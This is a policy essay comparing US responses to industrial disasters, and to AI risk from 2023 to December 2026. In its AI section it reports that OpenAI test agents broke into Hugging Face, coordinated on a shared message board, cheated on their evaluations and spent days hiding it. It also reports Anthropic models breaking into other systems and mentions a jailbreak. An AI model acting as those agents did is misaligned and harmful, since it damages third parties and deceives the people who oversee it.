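Oil spills and nuclear accidents both have someone to blame, so opposing sides compete to explain what went wrong. After the Exxon Valdez spill, television viewers could see oil on the beaches and dead seabirds. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation and caused no measurable injuries. Birkland concluded that these intangible effects produced less concrete results, partly because nuclear politics was already polarised. Supporters and opponents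 had been testifying against each other for years. Opponents could cite the accident as proof that reactors were dangerous, and supporters could cite the small release as proof that the safeguards had worked.

Reactor safety changed after 1979, but mostly through new requirements from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an inspection body that the industry set up that December. Birkland's comparison depends heavily on one very large spill and one American reactor accident, so it cannot separate the effect of visible damage from the effect of political conditions. The 2010 Gulf spill helps separate them because the damage was highly visible but politics had become much more divided.

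### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling a well for BP about 40 miles off Louisiana on 20 April 2010 when gas rushed up the pipe and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed that should have sealed the well, failed, and oil flowed for 87 days.

During the spill, people who had worked on the 1990 Act told Greenwire reporter Anne Mulkern that a new law might be even harder to pass. She noted that the 1990 Act had taken about 18 months even though both parties, the industry and environmental groups agreed it was needed.

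House Democrats took up a bill to overhaul the leasing of federal land and waters for energy, which Nick Rahall of West Virginia had introduced in 2009. They added standards for blowout preventers and a provision removing the 1990 Act's $75 million limit on an offshore operator's liability for damages beyond cleanup costs. The bill also contained a new fee on oil and gas from federal leases and money for conservation. These had little to do with the spill and made the bill easier to attack as a tax. It passed the House on 30 July by 209 votes to 193.

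Senate majority leader Harry Reid had just given up on a climate bill for lack of votes. He offered a narrower package on oil spills and energy, then withdrew it on 3 August. Republicans opposed it, and some Democrats from oil-producing states objected that unlimited liability would drive smaller companies out of offshore drilling because they could not get insurance. BP had capped the well in mid-July. It had also agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims and not to rely on the $75 million limit. These steps helped the victims but gave them less reason to press for a law. Republicans won the House that November.

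The executive branch did more. The Minerals Management Service had leased the seabed, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs, so it both earned money from drilling and policed it. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general had reported that some of the agency's staff accepted gifts from oil companies. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, did not need a vote in Congress to break up the agency. He ordered the break-up in May 2010, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue.

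The main rule on blowouts, the well control rule, came in April 2016, six years after the BP spill. It required equipment that could centre a drill pipe before cutting it, because the pipe in BP's well had buckled and the blades had not cut it cleanly. It also set requirements for inspections, monitoring from shore and certification by outside experts approved by the safety bureau. In 2019 the Trump administration dropped the approval requirement and relaxed some of the testing and monitoring, but left about four-fifths of the provisions unchanged. The Biden administration restored a few of the altered provisions in 2023. The revisions were milder than those to the chemical accident rule, perhaps because the industry had written many of the underlying technical standards.

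Congress eventually passed one significant law in response to the spill. The 2012 measure, part of a highway bill, sent 80 percent of the water pollution penalties to the five Gulf states for restoration, and Gulf legislators who disagreed about drilling could agree on it.

### East Palestine and the Railway Safety Act

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern train derailed at East Palestine, a town of fewer than 5,000 people near the Pennsylvania border. Eleven of the cars carried hazardous materials. Three days later, fearing an explosion, the authorities had the vinyl chloride in five tank cars released and burned, which sent a black cloud over the town. The National Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the burn was unnecessary.

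The Board traced the derailment to an overheated wheel bearing. The train had passed three trackside detectors that showed the bearing getting hotter, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026*, but the company's policy did not require the crew to stop until it was too late. Federal rules do not require railways to have such detectors.

After a runaway oil train killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, the Obama administration required more advanced brakes on some trains carrying flammable liquids. The Trump administration repealed the requirement in 2018, though it would not have covered the East Palestine train.

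Ohio's senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J.D. Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act less than four weeks after the derailment. It would have required detectors, two-person crews and stricter standards for more kinds of hazardous cargo. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 10 May 2023, but only two Republicans, Vance and Eric Schmitt of Missouri, voted for it, as Grainnet's *Senate Committee Advances Rail Safety Bill* reported. The bill never reached the Senate floor. House Republican leaders said they would wait for the Board's report, which came out in June 2024, and the House did not vote on it either.

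The railways' best argument was against the two-person crew minimum that unions had wanted for years. The East Palestine train had three people aboard, and the Board did not fault them. *Congress makes big push to improve rail safety* (Spence, 2026) reports the industry's view that crew size should be settled in contract talks, and that freight rail companies and associations spent more than $33 million on lobbying in 2025.

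Senators introduced a third version in February 2026. The summary in *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His 'Railway Safety Act' Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill*, from the office of the Pennsylvania Democrat who leads the House effort, says detectors would have to be placed every 15 miles on average, compared with about 25 now. Vance was vice president by then. President Trump endorsed the bill in May as he sought union support for the midterms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). On 21 May a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to the bill renewing federal highway and transit programmes, then passed that bill 62 to 2. The Association of American Railroads (2026) complained of "extraneous mandates under the veil of safety".

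Since then the rail measure has been waiting for the highway bill, which was drafted slowly because several Senate committees share responsibility for it. The existing highway programmes were due to expire on 30 September, and in July the transportation secretary asked senators to attach the rail measure to any temporary extension. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs one of the committees, said she was leaning against it (Ogozalek and Marquette 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). The stopgap law of 2 September extended the highway programmes until 11 December, along with the chemical fees, but left out the rail provisions.

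The outgoing Congress has a few weeks left and must also meet a government funding deadline and deal with a farm bill. The rail bill will lapse in early January if Congress does not pass it. Maria Cantwell, a sponsor who expects to chair the Commerce Committee again, told the Washington Examiner that the bill was "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*).

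### What separated the three

Congress had a bill for each accident within four months, but the bills were not equally ready. Before the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress had argued over an oil spill bill for so long that only one main dispute remained, and the spill bore directly on it. The 2010 bill combined an older leasing plan with new safety rules. The rail bill included detectors to address the accident, but also crew rules that did not address it.

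The supporters also differed in strength. In 1989 the Senate's leader had spent years on the subject, and 19 states had laws to defend. In 2010 environmental groups were also fighting for a climate bill, and many people on the Gulf coast worked in the oil industry and resented the temporary ban on deepwater drilling that followed the spill. After the East Palestine derailment, the supporters included the rail unions and politicians of both parties from Ohio and Pennsylvania, but few Republicans from elsewhere until the president joined them.

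How opponents would fare without a new law probably mattered most. In 1990, oil companies faced unlimited liability in many states if Congress did nothing, so they wanted a federal law even though they lost the argument over whether it should override state laws. BP's well was in federal waters, where states could not set drilling rules. Federal law has also overridden most state rules on rail safety since 1970. When Ohio required two-person crews in 2023, the railways' association sued. Drillers and railways could therefore accept delay, which is easier to get from Congress than a favourable law.

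Other legislative business is a weaker explanation by itself, since the Congress that passed the Oil Pollution Act also passed major Clean Air Act amendments. It did hurt in 2010, when Democrats had just finished their health and financial laws and an election was three months away. The highway bill gives the rail measure a better chance than it would have alone. But Congress can instead extend highway spending for a few months at a time, which keeps roads funded without a decision on the rail measure.

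## AI risk, from the 2023 summits to December 2026

The US government has gone through the same cycle with artificial intelligence as it did with CFCs, but in four years instead of thirteen. In 2023 officials took up the risks of the most capable AI systems, partly because the people building them had warned about them. Officials dropped the subject over the next two years, then returned to it in the spring of 2026 after a new model proved very good at finding weaknesses in other people's software. In July a group of AI agents broke into another company's systems on their own. By early December the White House had obtained promises from six companies and three states had passed laws, but Congress had bills it had not passed, as with rail safety.

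### The first window, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its abilities, along with warnings about what later systems might do, opened the policy window even though it had done no notable harm. In 2023 researchers and company executives said publicly that such systems might help people make weapons or might escape human control. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for licensing of the most powerful models.

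The Biden administration began with voluntary safety commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023 and eight more made in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results with the government.

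Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and 26 other countries agreed there that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models.

The European Union already had a detailed bill, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models before passing it in 2024. Washington had no such bill ready, and the American measures depended on one president's executive action.

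### The retreat, 2024 to 2025

The strongest American proposal of this period was California's SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or very costly damage, and be able to shut them down. The state could have sued if a developer's failure to comply led to harm. Several prominent AI researchers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Meta, Google, OpenAI, venture capital firms and some academics who work with openly published models opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

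Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, blamed the timing. A rule against future dangers imposes paperwork at once but benefits nobody for years, so it attracts opponents more easily than supporters. Some advocates had also stressed AI-assisted pathogen design and lost credibility when early tests suggested that existing models added little to that danger. The veto left an organised opposition that could quickly reassemble. Leicht thought advocates would have done better to concentrate on testing institutes, which few people opposed, and to seek binding rules once the risks were more tangible.

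Congress did less than California. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered officials to end the measures that came from it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the reasoning at the time, which was that the United States was in a race, mainly with China, and would win it by leaving companies alone. In February Vice President Vance, who had sponsored the Railway Safety Act as a senator, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The summit was a successor to Bletchley, but its French hosts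 had shifted the emphasis to investment. The United States and Britain did not sign its closing statement.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's first director had already left and later joined the AI company Anthropic. Also in June, Senate Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes a plan to withhold federal broadband money from states unless they accepted a ten-year moratorium.

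### What survived

The Senate killed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as Mollenkamp recalls in *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* links to his later policy. But a president cannot override a state law by order. He can only sue, withhold some money or ask Congress to act.

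The states had meanwhile settled on milder laws than SB 1047. After vetoing that bill, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended transparency. Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, along those lines. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the new state bills left out SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

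AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three existing state laws, which all cover safety plans and incident reporting.

- **California.** SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish safety frameworks, and they have only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but the governor insisted on changes that moved it closer to California's law.
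- **Illinois.** SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a first among the states.

These laws bind the companies, but they mostly require disclosure, and none lets a state stop the release of a dangerous model. Their effect also depends on what officials do with the reports. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy well outside the state.

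The testing institute had also survived. Officials had removed the word "safety" from its name but kept its work, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand the institute. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, still considered the testing institute underfunded.

### Mythos, April and May 2026

According to Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (2026), Anthropic told the administration on 7 April about Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Mythos could find and exploit flaws in existing software, so Anthropic gave access to a limited group to let them repair their systems first. Klare notes that experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would have them before long, so withholding one model could only delay the danger.

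Anthropic was poorly placed to deliver this message because it had clashed with the Pentagon. In February it had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely shut it out of federal contracts.

Mythos still changed the administration's position. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, and had mostly engaged with the subject by trying to override state laws. Now they faced a danger that the government already knew how to think about. It threatened banks, utilities and military networks, which agencies with money and staff were responsible for protecting. Goldman (2026) observes in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*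 that the new discussion of testing focused on cyberwarfare and infrastructure, and much less on the ethical and existential concerns of the Biden years.

The administration first turned to the testing centre it had inherited. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier partnerships it had renegotiated. The centre reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do. The agreements are voluntary. Without the institute of 2023, though, officials would have had to hire testers and win the companies' trust during the alarm, so Leicht's advice about institutions looks good in hindsight.

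The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order under which companies would release AI models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of invited AI executives, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

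Twelve days later he signed a slightly narrower version in private. Its main provisions appear in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

1. Security agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
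3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and the government together choose the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get early access.

The order states that this section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence. Sacks and a White House economic official had pushed for that language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, though Lennett found a similar clause in the May draft. Sacks also got the review period cut from 90 days to 30, although some in industry wanted 14. A former counsel to Vance, quoted in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), thought Sacks had won on timing but lost overall, because Trump had signed practically the same document.

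Critics called the order both too weak and too intrusive. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont complained that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the order was not really voluntary and that such open-ended arrangements would let officials extend their control to other aspects of AI, including what models may output. Events soon gave Thierer's argument some support.

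Because the order's test for a covered model considers only its ability to carry out cyberattacks, a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its developers, would not be covered unless it was also capable of such attacks. The order also reduced the testing centre's role. The Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security run the process, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted.

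### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted foreign access to it with an "is-informed" letter, which lets the bureau impose a licence requirement on a particular company without first publishing a rule. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that the apparent triggers were a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic took the model offline altogether.

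The restrictions also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen security, and both models were available again by 1 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

This was the most forceful federal action on AI in 2026, and it relied on power over exports that Congress had already given the president for other purposes, chiefly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from rivals. The June order's promise not to create a licence did not limit that power. A developer that has seen a competitor's model disappear for almost three weeks is likely to volunteer for a review. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosures and access to the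 courts, but a private letter offered the public neither.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software much as a person would.

On 30 September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave a Senate subcommittee figures on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to evaluate their cybersecurity skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had developed ways to cheat on the tests and spent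 days trying to conceal it. Painter described the attack as an offshoot of that more ambitious effort. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other systems on three occasions.

The break-in met several of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden, nothing quite like it had happened before, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the direct victim was another AI company, and OpenAI knew what had happened before officials did and investigated itself. The break-in also revived the 2023 fear that AI systems might escape human control, a fear the June order had left out. It gave lawmakers who would not have discussed that fear in the abstract a hacking case to discuss.

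Within days, on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act.

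The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had taken it from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had published on 4 June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office shows that the draft already contained definitions of catastrophic risk, a part on CAISI and a role for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers' safety work. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes seven weeks of substantial revision between the draft and the bill. In the release from Rep. Trahan's office, cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the OpenAI incident as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

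The draft also included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) identified as the provision that had caused Trahan the most trouble. House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as long as it overrode the states so broadly. The bargain resembled the one over chemicals in 2016, when manufacturers accepted a stronger federal law in return for fewer state rules, but Democrats were warier this time.

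### Secret rules

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework for reviewing models. On 4 August officials showed a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies. Forlini reported that the White House did not intend to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and wrote that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller developers also complained, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

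In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, objected to the secrecy by signing ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that some details might have to stay confidential, but wanted the standards, structure and requirements made public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would favour those companies over small and open-source developers, and that Congress could not write a good law without seeing it. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release it, The Information reported.

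Classifying parts of the tests makes sense, since a list of what a model can break into would help an attacker. But the order classifies the measurement itself, and the framework that uses it is secret too, so outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible or whether a company passed. Trahan argued that her bill would put responsibility in the Commerce Department "out in the open where the public can see it".

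### Congress in September

The break-in drew more attention in September, when people inside the industry spoke up, than it had over the summer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was resigning from Anthropic and accused the two companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Two days later Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated at length and published a detailed report. The delay resembles the thalidomide case, in which the medical facts had been public for months before a newspaper made a story of them.

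Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed federal standards for tracking AI agents, which would be voluntary for most organisations. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) lists cybersecurity companies among the bill's supporters. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the California Democrat Adam Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies. He compared the moment with social media, where he thought Congress had failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

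Republican leaders did not want a law. Trump called the alarm a "hoax", wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The June export controls support his last point. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, offered a bill for a kill switch that the companies would control. He said a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections and probably afterwards (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

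The opponents' main argument was about China. At the hearing on 30 September, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet would allow uncontrolled agents in its own economy. The two positions are compatible, since China may well restrain its agents at home and still race to build more capable models.

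At the hearing, Hawley proposed making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing negligence and product liability law might apply, but that criminal statutes are hard to use because they usually require proof of human intent. He suggested holding companies strictly liable, whether or not they were careless, when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. A non-profit legal group had just sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law, asking for an injunction. OpenAI called the suit meritless.

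### The accord of 29 September

The day before the hearing, Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House. Trump signed a one-page accord with OpenAI's president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the main steps are for each company to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

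Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Some of the companies were already doing parts of it or had promised to, as several had in 2023. The text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the signatories' friends and rivals read the accord very differently. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only liability and regulation would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the race between developers.

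The accord is best understood as a way for both sides to avoid a law for now. The companies could point to outside auditors while Congress held hearings, and Trump could answer voters' fears without abandoning his opposition to regulation, which he had repeated that morning. The accord still committed companies that had resisted any oversight, including Meta, to a written list that a later Congress could copy.

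On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee the arrangement (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He had ordered the government to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" on the day of the accord. The force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who now leads the work that a standards agency began in 2023.

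Anthropic then damaged its reputation with its allies. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than under current law, and that passing a weak law while the policy window was open could prevent a stronger one later.

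### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was newly prominent in the campaign, but candidates mostly talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had probably decided few races, though the industry's campaign groups had done badly and groups that favoured safety rules had done well.

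The election therefore helped supporters of AI safety laws for reasons only loosely connected with safety, much as a dispute over drug prices helped lead to the 1962 drug law. Trump can still veto anything the new Congress passes.

### What binds in December 2026

In the United States, only the three state laws set safety duties specifically for developers of the most powerful models, and two of them do not take effect until January. American companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union must also follow the AI Act, whose rules for such models began to apply in August 2025. The federal government can restrict exports, as it did in June, and prosecute computer crimes, but neither power obliges a company to test a model or report an accident.

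The testing agreements, the review framework and the accord are voluntary. On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines for the accord, reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline without a completed audit.

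Three bills would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two new bills with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
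| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Release of models | Must meet government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block release | Needs approval in advance | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revised bill |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before it sold them. Testing before internal use matters because the Hugging Face agents were still being tested. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated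 AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If AI kept advancing at its pace since 2022, the models covered by then would be very different from the ones the drafters had in mind.

Companies now clear important models with officials, and the MONITOR Act would turn this practice into a formal licensing system. Sacks and others had fought to keep licensing out of the June order. Open licensing could at least include published criteria and a right of appeal, which the present arrangement lacks.

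None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although in September the FRONTIER Act was still meant to. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, and Trahan says she is still talking to him. Dropping preemption probably made the bill easier for Democrats to support, but it also removed the main benefit industry stood to gain from a federal law. Maloy is so far the only Republican on any of the three bills. Like the rail and DNA screening bills, all three will have to start again in the new Congress if they do not pass by early January.

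## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares sixteen episodes in chronological order. "Years sidelined" runs from when officials dropped the subject, or received a credible warning about it, to when it came back. Each proposal's age is given as of the event, or as of the measure if there was no event. The months run from the event to the signing or publication of the measure in the left-hand column. Several entries are judgements, especially the years sidelined, because officials seldom announce that they have stopped working on a risk.

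| Episode and measure | Trigger | Years sidelined | Prepared proposal and its age | Coalition | What moved industry | Months to measure | Undone since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: drug amendments, 1962 | Near miss | 23 | Kefauver's bill, 1 year | Kefauver, the FDA, later Kennedy | Nothing; it lost | 3 | Nothing major |
| Bhopal: right-to-know Act, 1986 | Disaster abroad, small leak at home | 3 | City and state laws, 1 year | Unions, firefighters, campaigners, some senators | Little; car makers resisted | 22 | Reporting loosened 2006, restored 2009 |
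| Ozone: Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientific finding | 4 | UN treaty talks, 3 years | EPA, campaigners, scientists, later DuPont | Threat of US-only rules; market for substitutes | 28 | Nothing; tightened |
| Exxon Valdez: Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Disaster | 14 | Bills in both houses, 14 years | Mitchell, 19 states | Unlimited liability under state laws | 17 | Oil tax lapsed 1995–2006 |
| Anthrax letters: bioterrorism Act, 2002 | Disaster | 5 | 1996 programme, 5 years | Both parties | No industry involved | 8 | Nothing major |
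| Financial crisis: Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Disaster | 10 | Born's questions, 10 years | Democrats, consumer groups, G20 | Its own divisions | 22 | Bank thresholds and consumer bureau; clearing stands |
| Deepwater Horizon: well control rule, 2016 | Disaster | 2 | Leasing bill, 1 year, not about blowouts | Interior Department, House Democrats | Nothing | 72 | About a fifth of provisions |
| Ferret flu studies: research policy, 2012 | Demonstration | 7 | Expert panel's list, 7 years | Advisory board, White House | No industry involved | 3 | Replaced 2026 |
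| West, Texas: EPA accident rule, 2017 | Disaster | 11 | Safety board's advice, 11 years, not used | White House, unions, residents | Nothing | 45 | Most repealed 2019, restored 2024, under review |
| Laboratory accidents: funding pause, 2014 | Near miss | 0 | None | Epidemiologists, White House | No industry involved | 4 | Lifted 2017 |
| Untested chemicals: reformed Act, 2016 | None | 14 | Lautenberg's bill, 11 years | Both parties, manufacturers, some campaigners | State and European laws | No event | Review procedure, repeatedly |
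| COVID-19: research policy, 2024 | Disaster, cause disputed | 2 | None | Biosecurity specialists | No industry involved | About 52 | Dropped 2025; ban followed 2026 |
| East Palestine: rail safety bill | Accident | 5 | Two-person crews, several years | Rail unions, local politicians, later Trump | Nothing | None after 46 | Nothing to undo |
| DNA orders: screening condition, 2024 | None; fear of AI misuse | 17 | Advisory board's standards, 17 years | Screening suppliers, specialists, later AI firms | Rivals that do not screen | No event | Replaced by a stricter policy, 2026 |
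| Mythos: testing order, 2026 | Demonstration | 1 | Testing institute, 2 years | Security agencies, some AI firms | Split | 2 | Nothing yet |
| Hugging Face break-in: accord, 2026 | Near miss | 1 | 2023 pledges, 3 years | White House, six companies | Prospect of a law | 2 | Nothing yet |

### Whether greater harm brings more action

The two biological disasters are the clearest evidence against this claim. The anthrax letters killed five people, and Congress passed a law within eight months. COVID-19 killed more than seven million, and the research policy that followed took more than four years to issue and never came into force. Americans knew at once that someone had mailed anthrax, but they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from.

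The 2008 crisis, Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez spill fit the pattern of great damage leading to a major statute. But the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill produced no comparable safety law, and the explosion in West, Texas, led only to a rule that is still in dispute. Ozone depletion had no identifiable victims, and the ferret studies and Mythos harmed nobody, yet all three led to new measures.

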